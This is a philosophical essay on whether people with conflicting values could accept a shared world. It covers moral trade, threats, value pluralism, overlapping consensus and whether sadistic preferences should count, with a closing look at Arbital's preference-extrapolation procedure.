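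### Trading across moral disagreements

People who disagree about morality can sometimes do better by bargaining than by fighting. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. She also cares somewhat about global poverty and gives about $100 a year to fight it. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the same cause. He doesn't think animals matter morally, but wouldn't find it hard to give up meat. They agree that Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty for as long as Paul stays vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they value much more.

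People on opposite sides of an issue can still trade. Ord describes two colleagues, Rebecca and Christopher, who each plan to give $1,000 to a campaign, hers for gun rights and his for gun control. Both also approve of the charity Oxfam. Suppose each scores a dollar to their own campaign at 1, a dollar to the other side at −1, and a dollar to Oxfam at 0.6.

| | Rebecca's score | Christopher's score |
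|---|---|---|
| Both give to their campaigns | 0 | 0 |
| Both give to Oxfam | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Only Rebecca switches to Oxfam | −400 | 1,600 |
| Only Christopher switches to Oxfam | 1,600 | −400 |

Their campaign gifts cancel out, so both prefer to send $2,000 to Oxfam. They can still prefer this deal if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each believes their own campaign is twice as effective as the other, the original plan is worth 500 to each of them instead of 0, which is still less than the deal is worth.

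But each would do best by breaking the agreement while the other kept it. To prevent cheating, they could show each other receipts, or put aside money that they would lose if they cheated. Ord thinks it is harder to know what the other person would have done without the deal. Victoria gets nothing for her money if Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, and Paul himself may not know whether he was.

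Real markets for moral trade have been small. During the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. In 2000, a Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state could vote for Al Gore while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. In 2012, the website Repledge offered to match Republican donations with Democratic ones and send the matched money to charity, but it closed before making any trades. Ord suspects it closed because of unresolved legal questions about political donations.

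The deal between Rebecca and Christopher makes both of them happier with how they spend their money, but it doesn't settle their disagreement about guns. It also depends on both of them approving of Oxfam, so a sadist and a victim who disagree about everything couldn't make a similar deal.

Trade could do more to satisfy a meddling preference. The believer could pay people to stop blaspheming, and those who only do it casually might accept, but others might see free speech as a core value and refuse at any price. Ord notes that such offers can encourage bad behaviour, such as starting to eat meat in the hope of being paid to stop. He doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people who saw their offers backfiring would withdraw them.

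### What trade could achieve on a larger scale

In their Forethought essay on convergence, the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think people are unlikely to agree on what is best even after reflection. They are more hopeful about trade. In one of their examples, most people want a pleasant but recognisable society in the Milky Way, and a minority of utilitarians want to fill the universe with as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have every other reachable galaxy.

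A small minority could do extremely well from trade. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies, and the majority owns 99 per cent of each. For the majority, the Milky Way is worth 99.5 points and all the others together are worth 0.5. For the minority, every galaxy is worth 0.1 points.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Each side uses its share of every galaxy | 99 | 1 |
| The majority takes the Milky Way, and the minority takes the rest | 99.5 | 99.9 |
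| The same division, if the majority also values every galaxy at 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.9 |

The minority gives up only its 1 per cent of the Milky Way, yet both sides gain. This trade is possible, but the two sides might agree on a different one, because a majority that bargained hard could demand more for the distant galaxies. If the majority's preferences are linear as well (third row), it would have 99 points before any trade and would never accept a trade that left it with 0.1.

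Groups can also gain from trade if they differ in how patient they are, how much risk they will accept or which places they care about. Sometimes the same resources can satisfy both sides. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might build a society whose members have plenty of both. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a hybrid good. They expect advanced AI to help by finding deals, making them easy to negotiate and enforcing contracts so that nobody can break them.

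Hybrid goods have limits. Groups with similar interests may have less to offer each other than groups with nothing in common. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both value worship, but of different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods at once, so each gains more by trading with Claudia.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a more precise limit on the gains from trade between groups with linear preferences. If two groups own one galaxy each, a perfect hybrid good would let each group get full value from both galaxies, so trade can at most double the value either gets. A hundredfold gain would require 100 such groups and a single use of resources that was almost ideal for all of them, which is implausible.

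That essay proposes a different kind of trade, which could help a great deal even if everyone's preferences are linear. Imagine a million people who each own a galaxy, which they can fill with copies of themselves or with happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies at 1,000, a galaxy of happy civilisations at 1 and other people's copies at nothing. If each acts alone, they all make copies and each scores 1,000. If they all switch to happy civilisations, each scores a million.

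So even a weak shared value could determine what almost everyone does. This helps Ruthenis's case, because people wouldn't have to care more about flourishing than about their own projects, as long as enough of them cared a little and they could coordinate. With only 500 people, though, the switch would leave each with 500, and they would be better off making copies.

Coordination is the difficult part. Someone who keeps making copies while the other 999,999 switch scores 1,000,999, so everyone has a reason to cheat. Governments solve this today through taxes. The essay reports an earlier hope that advanced AI would let people solve it by voluntary contract, but finds the problem surprisingly hard to escape. For example, people might avoid paying for a shared good by altering their own minds to stop valuing it. The essay therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping a government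 that can tax people for goods they vote for, which goes well beyond Nozick's minimal state.

They also warn that a shared value might be worthless or bad, and that people with some plausible preferences would not respond to the trade at all. For example, someone who always spends a fixed fraction of their wealth on each kind of good, whatever it costs, would not spend more on the shared one.

### How threats exploit other people's values

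Trade and threats both depend on knowing what someone else cares about. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice doesn't care either way. Alice could offer to treat animals well if Bob pays her, which might be an ordinary moral trade. Or she could threaten to mistreat many animals she would otherwise have left alone unless Bob hands over resources.

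Suppose carrying out the threat would cost Alice one unit, and Bob considers the result as bad as losing 50. If he believes her, he should be willing to pay almost 50 units to prevent it. The more he cares about animals, the more she can demand, and if he didn't care about them she couldn't demand anything. Whether he pays or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. If she offered him an honest trade instead, he could refuse and be no worse off.

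Alice has to convince Bob that she would carry out her threat, since mistreating the animals gains her nothing once he has refused. In a summary of the essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, Will MacAskill suggests that groups might make binding commitments, or even modify themselves, so that they would have to carry out their threats. Unbreakable contracts could therefore make threats more believable as well as trade safer. If Alice had committed to her threat and Bob had committed never to give in, she would carry it out and both would lose.

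A few threats that are carried out could outweigh a great deal of successful trade. Suppose people use 99 per cent of all resources well and 1 per cent to carry out threats, and each unit used on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit used well does good. The total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't offer figures like these as a forecast. They say they have not studied threats closely, and that researchers publish little about them because the ideas might help people make threats.

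Even if nobody ever carried out a threat, the people most willing to make threats could take most of the resources from everyone else. A law against threats might prevent this, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that all the groups would accept one or that it would last. They think threats are serious enough to be worth preventing even if that requires large sacrifices.

Trade can also fail in less dramatic ways. If a handful of people hold all the power, many moral views will have nobody to bargain for them. A majority can prevent trade by banning it. MacAskill gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries have criminalised, though a hedonist might regard them as some of the best things money can buy.

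### Better than now and nearly the best

Drexler defends the weaker conclusion that almost everyone could be better off than they are now. Ord's claim is narrower, since a moral trade only has to improve things according to the people who make it, and outsiders may think it makes the world worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask a much more demanding question, whether the future could achieve most of the value that any future could. They think trade is the most likely way to get there, but they don't think it's likely to succeed.

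MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5 to 10 per cent of the best we could achieve. He put the figure at under 1 per cent in an earlier book, and raised it partly because of arguments about trade. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an exchange with readers, Moorhouse explains that even a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value could be wildly better than today, with more joy, freedom and discovery than people have ever had.

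Drexler could therefore be right even if MacAskill's estimate is far too high. A reader in the same thread went further and questioned whether it makes sense to aim for the best future at all. Since MacAskill and Moorhouse expect us to miss it, the reader would rather improve society step by step and settle for a future that is very good and likely to last. That seems sensible when people disagree about what would be best, but they can also disagree about whether a particular step is an improvement. People who value wilderness, for example, might object to filling a planet with happy people, even if others saw it as progress.

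Being better off than now doesn't guarantee that someone finds the world acceptable, either. Moorhouse describes a person who would call the future great as long as their own neighbourhood was how they wanted it and nothing morally repugnant happened elsewhere. This person wants something close to an acceptable world, and trade might provide it cheaply if few people wanted to do the repugnant things. But the believer might be a thousand times richer and still find the world intolerable, because the blasphemers would also be a thousand times richer and have less reason to take the believer's money.

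## The view that core values themselves conflict

Abundance and trade made the believer and the blasphemers richer but didn't bring them closer to agreement. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that clashes between basic values are a normal part of human life, and that a world without them is impossible even in theory. His view, called value pluralism, holds that there are many genuine goods, that some exclude one another, and that no single scale ranks them all.

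### Goods that exclude one another

Berlin, in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, gives liberty and equality as an example of conflicting values. If the powerful have total liberty, the weak lose any chance of a decent life, so protecting the weak requires restricting the powerful. Strict justice is also incompatible with mercy. In a message for a ceremony in 1994, Berlin adds that someone who learns they have an incurable disease gains knowledge but becomes neither happier nor freer.

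These conflicts can arise even when people agree about what is good. Berlin thinks nearly everyone values liberty, security, happiness, justice and knowledge. People who value all of them still have to decide how much of one to give up for another, and they could decide differently.

Reflection might not resolve these conflicts either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berlin believed we could end them permanently only by changing the values so much that we had abandoned them. For example, we could redefine justice so that it always included mercy, but someone who cared about strict justice would have lost what they cared about.

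Even if Berlin is right and every world lacks something important, people might still find some of those worlds acceptable. Suppose a society can have any mix of liberty and equality with scores that total no more than 10. If one citizen needs at least 4 for liberty and another needs at least 4 for equality, a score of 5 for each satisfies both citizens. If those minimums were 7, no available mix would satisfy both.

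Berlin's main example is the conflict between total liberty and total equality, and he advises trading some of one for some of the other. He also holds that all human beings share a core of values and that our first duty is to avoid extreme suffering. To conclude that no world could satisfy nearly everyone, we would need to add that many people's minimum demands are too high to be met together. Berlin says only that some people treat a value such as justice as absolute.

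### Peace without agreement

The political philosopher John Gray is more pessimistic. In a passage from *Two Faces of Liberalism* reprinted in the magazine Mere Orthodoxy, he describes two reasons for tolerating people who live differently. One is the hope that everyone will eventually agree on the best way to live. The other is the belief that people can flourish in many ways and need terms of peace. Gray wants liberals to give up the hope of agreement and look for terms of peace, which he calls a *modus vivendi*, Latin for "way of living".

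Gray thinks that reason often can't rank conflicting values, and he doubts that appealing to rights avoids the problem. Rossi (2017), in *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism?*, explains that, for Gray, rights exist to protect people's interests, so when two rights clash, we have to decide which interest matters more, which is what people disagreed about in the first place. In Gardels's *What Comes After Liberalism*, Gray gives an example: gay people's freedom from discrimination can conflict with a religious school's freedom to hire whom it wants.

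Gray does set some limits. A settlement must keep the peace and protect the few basic interests that he thinks all human beings happen to share. But groups understand these interests differently. Rossi accepts that one group might understand them in a way that made any settlement with its neighbours impossible, though he assumes this would be rare.

A Hoover Institution review of Gray's book points out a weakness in some of his examples. Gray says that nobody could combine the lives of a soldier, a day trader, a monk and a carer for people with leprosy without losing something. That may be true, but four different people can live those lives comfortably in the same liberal society. People need not come into conflict because they pursue goods that no one person could combine.

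Gray's argument is stronger when a way of life needs a whole community to take part. The review accepts that liberal societies exclude some such ways of life, since a sect that forced a Taliban-like life on its children would probably face charges of abuse. Gray's own settlements might exclude such a sect too. *Pluralism After Liberalism* (Mehta, 1997) argues that under modern conditions any half-decent *modus vivendi* will look more like liberalism than Gray thinks.

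### Wanting to be first

Some desires conflict because they are about how a person ranks against others. If two people each want to be the most admired person alive, at most one of them can succeed. Economists call goods like this positional. The two people would still be competing for the same place if we described their desires more broadly as wanting high status.

Most people's ambitions are more modest. Suppose everyone needs to be in the top tenth of some ranking. If there is only one ranking, nine people in ten will be disappointed. If there are ten rankings, such as chess, cooking and gardening, there are enough top places for everyone, as long as nobody takes a top place in two of them and each person cares about the ranking in which they do well.

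Adding more status rankings won't satisfy someone who wants to be above everyone at whatever society most admires. It also won't satisfy someone who wants to rule, because a ruler needs other people to obey. Simulated subjects wouldn't be enough for someone who wants real people's admiration.

Even so, the desire for rank is a limited objection to the claim that nearly everyone could accept the same world. Most people would like more status than they have, but they seem able to live without it, which suggests that it is a specific desire and not a core value. The objection would be much stronger if many people would reject any world in which they weren't near the top.

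### Convictions about what other people do

Moral convictions are harder to accommodate. Someone who thinks killing animals for food is murder can't accept a world that permits it merely because they don't have to eat meat, just as an opponent of slavery couldn't accept it on the grounds that they didn't have to own slaves.

The vegetarian's conviction looks like a meddling preference because it is about how other people live, but the vegetarian would reply that it is about the animal. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, notes that liberals already refuse to let parents torture their children in their own living rooms. The child has a claim to protection even though the living room is private. Whether eating meat is a private matter therefore depends on whether the animal has a similar claim, which the vegetarian and the meat eater disagree about.

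The liberal rule against harming others doesn't settle conflicts between core values. According to the Hoover review, Gray objects to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill's version because people with different ideas of the good will also have different ideas of harm.

Technology could remove some of these conflicts. If companies could grow meat without killing animals, and it tasted the same and cost no more, most meat eaters would lose very little, because few of them value the killing itself. This would work because the conflict is between a specific desire, to eat meat, and a core value, that animals shouldn't be killed. It wouldn't resolve the conflict with someone whose religion requires animal sacrifice. Core values can also conflict over abortion, when one person sees it as killing a child and another sees a ban as taking away a woman's control of her own body.

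A few disputes like this could leave many people dissatisfied. Suppose 10 per cent of people find the result of each dispute unacceptable, however society settles it. One dispute would leave 90 per cent satisfied. With five disputes, if people's positions on each were independent of their positions on the others, only 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, would find all five results acceptable. With ten disputes, the figure would be about 35 per cent.

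But a person's view on one moral issue tends to predict their views on others. If the same 10 per cent lost every dispute, the other 90 per cent would be satisfied however many disputes there were. The case against a widely acceptable world therefore depends on three things that surveys can partly measure: how many people hold such convictions, how firmly they hold them, and whether the same people keep losing.

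### Conflicts that evolution produces

In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, Geoffrey Miller (2022) argues from thirty years of studying evolutionary psychology that conflicts of interest are everywhere. He asks whether an AI system could serve the interests of humanity in general, and starts with the example of a single household. A robot that works for two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's can't please all of them all the time.

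Evolutionary biologists study similar conflicts between genes, individuals, groups and species, whose interests only partly overlap. Miller argues that natural selection will keep producing some conflict between living things as long as they reproduce and compete for finite resources, and that it won't turn humanity into a single organism whose members all want the same thing.

This is a good reason to doubt that everyone could have the same ideal world, but a weaker reason to think core values must conflict. People's values differ from what would spread their genes. A couple may be entirely happy with their choice not to have children, for example. And even when the interests of people in a household partly diverge, there can still be a world they can all live with. Miller himself says most people in most cultures agree that murder is worse than assault and that assault is worse than theft.

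A commenter named Charlie replied that nearly everyone would welcome some improvements to today's world, such as saving people who are dying of cancer. Charlie accepted that we may never be able to satisfy every wish to dominate or kill, and suggested doing the good things that are possible.

Miller agreed in principle but thought it would be very difficult in practice, because so many issues become politically polarised. He pointed out that people can't even agree to spend much public money on research into longer lives. He said billions of people believe death is natural and good, and that they might consider an AI system evil if it invented ways to regenerate the body.

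Miller's example is weak evidence against Charlie's claim. Voters may refuse to fund research because they would rather spend the money on something else, and still be glad of the treatment. Many people who think death is natural also want doctors to cure their cancer. Anyone who didn't want a longer life could decline it, so only people who objected to *other* people living longer would still have a complaint.

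But Charlie claims only that nearly everyone could be better off than they are now. A vegetarian whose cancer has gone into remission is much better off, but still lives in a world that permits what they consider murder.

### Agreeing on terms instead of a best world

Many liberal philosophers accept that people will never agree on the best world, and look for terms on which they could live together. Nozick, for example, proposes communities that anyone may leave. The philosopher John Rawls developed the most influential version of this approach.

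In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) observes that free societies will always contain conflicting religions and philosophies, and that a government could make everyone share one of them only by oppression. He therefore looks for principles of justice that apply only to a society's main institutions and that people with different beliefs could each support for their own reasons. He calls this shared support an overlapping consensus.

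His example has three groups of citizens. One supports religious toleration and the basic liberties because its faith teaches that belief must be free. Another supports them because it follows the moral philosophy of Kant or Mill. The third has no wider theory but thinks these political values normally outweigh anything that conflicts with them. All three reach the same principles from different premises.

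Rawls wants more than a *modus vivendi*, which he compares to a treaty that two hostile states keep only while it suits them. His test is whether a group would still support the principles if it became powerful enough to ignore them, as his three groups would. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this test because both believed that rulers had a duty to stamp out heresy. Whichever side became dominant would have ended any agreement to tolerate the other.

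Rawls doesn't claim that such a consensus is always possible. Even utilitarians might not join it, because restricting a few people's liberties could sometimes produce more welfare overall. Some people also believe that certain truths are important enough to justify a civil war, perhaps because they think a whole people's salvation depends on them. Rawls says we may then have no alternative but to tell them they are wrong. He would say no more than necessary, but having to tell them this means the terms can't be neutral between everyone's core values.

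The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. For instance, two judges might both rule that an employer dismissed someone unlawfully, though one cares most about individual liberty and the other about equality. If people disagree about an abstract question, Sunstein notes, they move to a more particular one.

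This is the opposite of Ruthenis's approach, which looks for agreement by making descriptions broader. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argues that both approaches are useful. People can write a constitution together because they agree on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech", and they can live under it because they agree on particular practices. But two people who endorse freedom of speech may disagree about whether it covers blasphemy, and two people who agree about one case may not know how to settle the next.

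The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the best-known agreement of this kind. A committee whose members had very different beliefs and cultures agreed on a list of rights, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the declaration on 10 December 1948. V. Bradley Lewis recounts that when someone asked the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain how such agreement was possible, he answered that people could agree on the rights "provided no one asks us why."

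Moyn, in *On the champions of human rights*, says that Maritain wasn't directly involved in making the Declaration, so this is not a drafter's account. Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, also describes his role as marginal, though Maritain did meet some of the main drafters.

The Declaration shows that people can agree on a text without agreeing on the reasons for it, but they may have agreed more easily because they didn't expect strict enforcement. One reader of Miller's essay suggested that powerful AI systems should obey human authorities within the limits of the Declaration and other human rights law. Another replied that this law is so weakly enforced that following it rigidly would be a drastic change.

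### Respecting values without adopting them

While Rawls and Sunstein describe what people might agree on, Carlsmith asks how we should treat people whose values we don't share. In Carlsmith's view, being nicer than "Clippy" (an imaginary AI system that turns everything, including people, into paperclips) involves giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it. For example, you can leave your neighbour's stamp collection alone, and even help with it when helping is easy, without coming to care about stamps.

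Carlsmith imagines people who mainly want to make paperclips. They are kind, they obey the law, and they fill their own garages with boxes of paperclips. Most liberals would leave them alone, as they would a Mormon or someone who likes noise music.

Now suppose the group becomes extremely powerful through honest work and fair trade. Its members still respect everyone's rights, and everyone else has far more space and wealth than people have today, but most of the resources in the universe become paperclips. Carlsmith considers this a catastrophic waste, but he insists that it is very different from killing people and taking what they own. Others may compete with the group for unclaimed resources, but they don't have the justification for violence that they would have against an invader.

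He accepts that fair terms could permit something even worse. Everyone might respect property rights and democratic laws while love, joy and eventually consciousness disappeared, perhaps because beings capable of them kept losing out to more efficient competitors. To prevent this, people who care about love and joy would need enough power to keep them in the world.

### Whether accepting the terms means endorsing the world

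Carlsmith could therefore accept the terms on which the paperclip makers became powerful and still think the result was terrible. Similarly, voters on the losing side of an election can accept the winner's right to govern without believing the winner will govern well. "Accepting" a world can mean choosing not to fight it or judging it good enough. A vegetarian who obeys the law and campaigns peacefully against slaughterhouses accepts the world only in the first sense.

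For some people, accepting fair terms comes much closer to endorsing the world those terms produce. Rawls's religious citizens might be sad when their neighbours leave the church, but they believe faith has to be free, so they would consider a world without that freedom worse. If living on fair terms is one of their core values, a world with fair terms may be good enough for them, even though they think many people use their freedom badly.

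But a commitment to fair terms doesn't remove a person's other core values. Suppose the vegetarian finds it intolerable that people kill animals, and equally intolerable to force a moral view on people who reject it. As long as their neighbours want to eat meat, permitting it violates one value and banning it violates the other. This is the conflict Berlin describes, but within a single person. The vegetarian could fully endorse only a world in which everyone else had freely chosen to stop eating meat.

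## Whether a sadist's preferences should count

A sadist wants another person to suffer, and so can't defend this desire as a way of protecting anyone, as someone who wants to close slaughterhouses can. Most people would say the sadist's desire deserves no weight, but this is hard to justify for anyone who thinks a good world is one that gives people what they want.

Suppose Max enjoys watching a stranger called Vera in pain. He has his facts right, and reflection hasn't changed his mind, though it might change other sadists'. An evening of torture lowers Vera's wellbeing by 1,000 units and raises Max's by 5. Unlike the pizza lover's and seafood lover's scores, these figures are meaningful only if we can measure one person's gain against another's loss.

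### Counting the preference and letting the victim outweigh it

The simplest policy is to count Max's enjoyment like anyone else's. The torture then has a net value of 5 − 1,000 = −995, so it is much worse than no torture, and nobody has to decide which pleasures deserve to count. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart took this view because he thought that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that sadists disgust us because in practice they always do harm.

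The result changes if Max has company.

| People watching | Their total gain | Vera's loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,000 | −995 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 201 | 1,005 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000 | 4,999,000 |

Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses a reply by the philosopher R. M. Hare, who accepted that utilitarians would have to satisfy a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews if it were intense enough to outweigh all the victims' suffering. But Hare said that no actual Nazi had such an intense desire, and that fantastic cases are a poor test of a moral theory. Chang answers that nobody's desire has to be unusually intense, because we can leave each person's hatred as it is and increase the number of haters or reduce the number of victims. A camera makes it easy to add people, since a film of Vera could reach a million viewers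 who each enjoy it mildly.

If sadistic pleasure counts at a hundredth of its value, each viewer adds 0.05, and the total turns positive at 20,001 viewers. A smaller weight raises the number of viewers needed, but at any weight above zero, enough viewers will still make the total positive.

Hare also hoped that people would soon lose harmful desires if institutions discouraged them. They may, but Chang points out that we would still oppose genocide even if the majority's hatred were permanent.

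Even when the total comes out against torture, this method ignores where the wellbeing comes from, which seems important. Sen compared two ways a government could make a poor person better off at a rich person's expense: taxing the rich person, or letting the poor person torture the rich person for pleasure. If each person's wellbeing is the same in both cases, a theory based only on levels of wellbeing implies that they are equally good.

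### Leaving the preference out

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi proposes leaving out preferences like Max's altogether. Harsanyi wants society to satisfy people's "true" preferences, which are close to what Yudkowsky calls extrapolated ones. He recognizes that this won't exclude wishes like Max's, which may be well informed, so he separately excludes preferences that arise from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

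Harsanyi excludes sadistic preferences because he thinks utilitarian duties come from general goodwill towards other people. My goodwill towards Max can't oblige me to help him hurt Vera, whom I also wish well. Harsanyi excludes the hostile part of Max's personality from the moral community, but Max himself remains a member, so we should still care whether he has enough to eat.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would exclude much more. As Chang describes it, Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, which are for one's own goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. A white applicant might favour a law school that excludes black students because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin would count only personal preferences, because otherwise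 a person's share would depend partly on how much other people liked or respected them.

Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of "double counting". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving them out looks more like undercounting, since it ignores some of what certain people want. Chang agrees that Dworkin's phrase assumes what he needs to prove.

Dworkin had a better argument about a Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jews. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences matter equally, so they have to reject the Nazi's theory that Jews matter less. Dworkin thought they couldn't then be neutral about satisfying a preference based on that theory. This doesn't help with Max, who has no theory. He may agree that Vera matters as much as he does and still enjoy her pain, as other people enjoy opera. He could even call his preference personal,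 since he wants an enjoyable evening for himself.

Excluding external preferences removes kind preferences along with cruel ones. A wish for strangers to have enough food is external, and so is the vegetarian's wish for animals to live.

### Counting happiness instead

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Harsanyi should have gone further and counted happiness instead of preferences. In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, Ng (1999) imagines two people, one of whom cares about the other. Under one policy, the first person would have a happiness of 2 and the second would have 7. Under another, the first would have 6 and the second 2. The first policy produces more total happiness, 9 against 8.

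But suppose the second person also values each point of the first person's happiness at half a point. If we add up preferences, the totals become 10 and 11, and the second policy wins. The first person's happiness then counts one and a half times, which Ng thinks is unfair to the second person, however generous they are.

The same reasoning applies to malice. Suppose someone's preference satisfaction falls by half a point for each point of happiness Vera gains. If we add up preference satisfaction, Vera's happiness counts for only half as much as it should. With two such people it counts for nothing, and with three the total rises when she becomes less happy. Adding up only happiness avoids this.

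Ng's proposal doesn't exclude Max's pleasure. Ng would ignore a pure concern about someone else's welfare but count the feelings that their welfare produces in us. A mother's grief for her child is real suffering, so it belongs in the total. By the same rule, the pleasure Max gets from watching Vera belongs there too, and 201 viewers are again enough to justify torturing her. The proposal does exclude the preference of someone who wants Vera to suffer but would feel nothing when she did.

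One response is to deny that sadistic pleasure benefits the sadist. *Evil pleasure*, a paper on this question, mentions the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks a good life consists in enjoying what is excellent. On this ancient view, Max gains nothing from watching torture. But Max would say he enjoyed it very much, and *Evil pleasure* finds few explicit arguments for the view.

### Whether exclusion assumes the answer

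Preference-based theories attract people partly because they don't require anyone to judge how others should live. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi himself says it would be morally unacceptable to make a competent adult live by our values, and that we have no rational grounds for defining their interests by anything except their own informed preferences. A critic can fairly ask why this stops applying when the adult is Max. If we exclude one preference because it is bad, someone else may want to exclude the blasphemer's for the same reason.

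Harsanyi can answer that what is good for Max and what other people owe him are separate questions. Max's preferences determine what is good for him, so Harsanyi doesn't have to say that Max is mistaken about his own interests. But anyone who proposes adding up everyone's interests has already taken a moral position on what people owe each other. When Harsanyi excludes sadistic preferences, he relies on the same goodwill that led him to add up preferences in the first place.

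Excluding some preferences does rest on a moral judgement, but so does counting everyone equally. This reply works well for sadism and malice, but less well for resentment and envy, the other items on Harsanyi's list. If Vera resents Max and wants him in prison, her resentment is hostile, but many people would think it should be considered. Envy can also be hard to separate from a sincere belief that wealth should be distributed more equally.

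In *Laundering preferences*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2010) tries to avoid the moral judgement by finding reasons within people's own preferences. He starts from the problem that a calculation of utility can't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging a sadist. The usual remedy is to give people rights, which would stop the government from torturing Vera. But officials would still have treated Max's wish as a reason for torture, and Goodin thinks this already disrespects her. He would remove the wish before the calculation begins.

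Some of his reasons are convincing where they apply. If a person wishes they didn't have a cruel desire, ignoring it respects what they want overall. People may also agree to give up their wishes about each other's lives, provided everyone does the same. But Max is happy with his desire and has made no such agreement.

Goodin argues that a sadist's own preferences imply that public policy should respect everyone's dignity. In his view, humiliating a person is more satisfying than kicking a dog only because people have a dignity that dogs lack, and the sadist would lose that satisfaction if policy stopped recognising that dignity. He concludes that officials should respect everyone's dignity even if the sadist demands the opposite. The argument may work for someone who enjoys humiliating people, but Max enjoys other people's pain. And even someone who needs society to respect people in general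 could want it to make an exception for one victim.

Goodin's approach therefore still requires a moral judgement, but I see no good reason why a theory of preferences shouldn't include one.

Like Kosoy's denosing, exclusion settles whose preference should give way without reconciling Max to the result.

### Satisfying the sadist without a victim

Perhaps Max could have what he wants without anyone getting hurt. Commenters on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* argued about whether this is possible. One suggested that sadists really want the enjoyment they get from power over others, so technology could give them the same feeling, or a stronger one, without the power. As evidence, the commenter said that a sadist who started to feel awful whenever he exercised that power would probably stop.

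Habryka replied that the same reasoning would turn every preference into a preference for enjoyment. That reasoning leads to wireheading, in which people stimulate their own pleasure directly and give up the things that used to cause it. Some people might choose this, but he doubted that most would.

The commenter then divided preferences into those we would lose if satisfying them stopped feeling good, such as watching films, and those we would keep, such as looking after our children. They placed the enjoyment of power over others in the first group, but wouldn't bet the fate of the world on being right.

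Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that the feeling is enough. Someone might stop seeing their friends if they no longer enjoyed it, and still refuse to swap them for actors. Harsanyi similarly says of ordinary desires that people want real love and success, not just a convincing illusion of them. A sadist may likewise want the suffering to be real.

If Max only wants the feeling, a film or a game might satisfy him. If he has to believe that the suffering is real, someone could deceive him with an actor or a simulation. But like the pilgrim at a simulated holy site, he still wouldn't have what he wanted. If he wants Vera herself to suffer, no substitute would satisfy his preference.

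A simulation that can suffer is a victim too. Habryka thinks this is unlikely in many cases. He argues that the ideal cow for producing meat would be a mass of growing cells with no feelings, and that someone designed purely to be defeated in battle might not suffer either. But a victim who felt nothing would not satisfy people who want the full depth of another person's suffering, and he accepts that his argument doesn't cover them.

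It may be impossible to tell whether a very detailed simulation feels anything. If each simulation has a 1 per cent chance of feeling something, and sadists order a billion of them, the expected number of victims is ten million. The risk is smallest with crude simulations, but those are also the least likely to fool Max.

### Excluding people who would disregard everyone else

The remaining proposal is to look at how people would treat others if they had power. Arbital's article on extrapolating everyone's preferences offers it as an answer to what it calls the "selfish bastards" problem, Yudkowsky's worry that most people might vote to allow the torture of newly created artificial people. The article supposes that 90 per cent would do so even after ideal reflection. The system's builders would then have used it to bring about something they consider horrific. Fairness to the 90 per cent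 is a weak reason to go ahead, because it ignores fairness to the artificial people.

Arbital suggests a procedure with several stages:

1. The system works out what everyone would want after reflection. It ignores any worry they have about the check that follows, so that they can't adjust their wishes to pass it.
2. It works out what the project's contributors would want, and gives them a single vote for or against the result. They can't amend it, and they have to judge whether it is too horrible to allow, not whether they could get something better.
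3. If they reject it, the system starts again with everyone, but removes the parts of people's reasoning that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote on the new result. If they reject that as well, the system shuts down safely.

The third stage is arguably fair because anyone it excludes will find it hard to object. If it is all right to act without regard for others, the contributors may disregard these people and exclude them. If it isn't, the excluded people can't complain about losing the part of themselves that would act that way. Arbital defends shutting the system down by arguing that fairness doesn't oblige people to run something they would regret having built.

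This has an advantage over Harsanyi's list, because nobody has to decide which desires are antisocial. But it tests for disregard rather than cruelty. If Max would ignore everyone once he had power, the third stage removes that part of him. If instead he would consult everyone and look after them generously, with the single exception of Vera, he might well pass. Someone who would take everything for themselves but has no wish to hurt anyone would fail.

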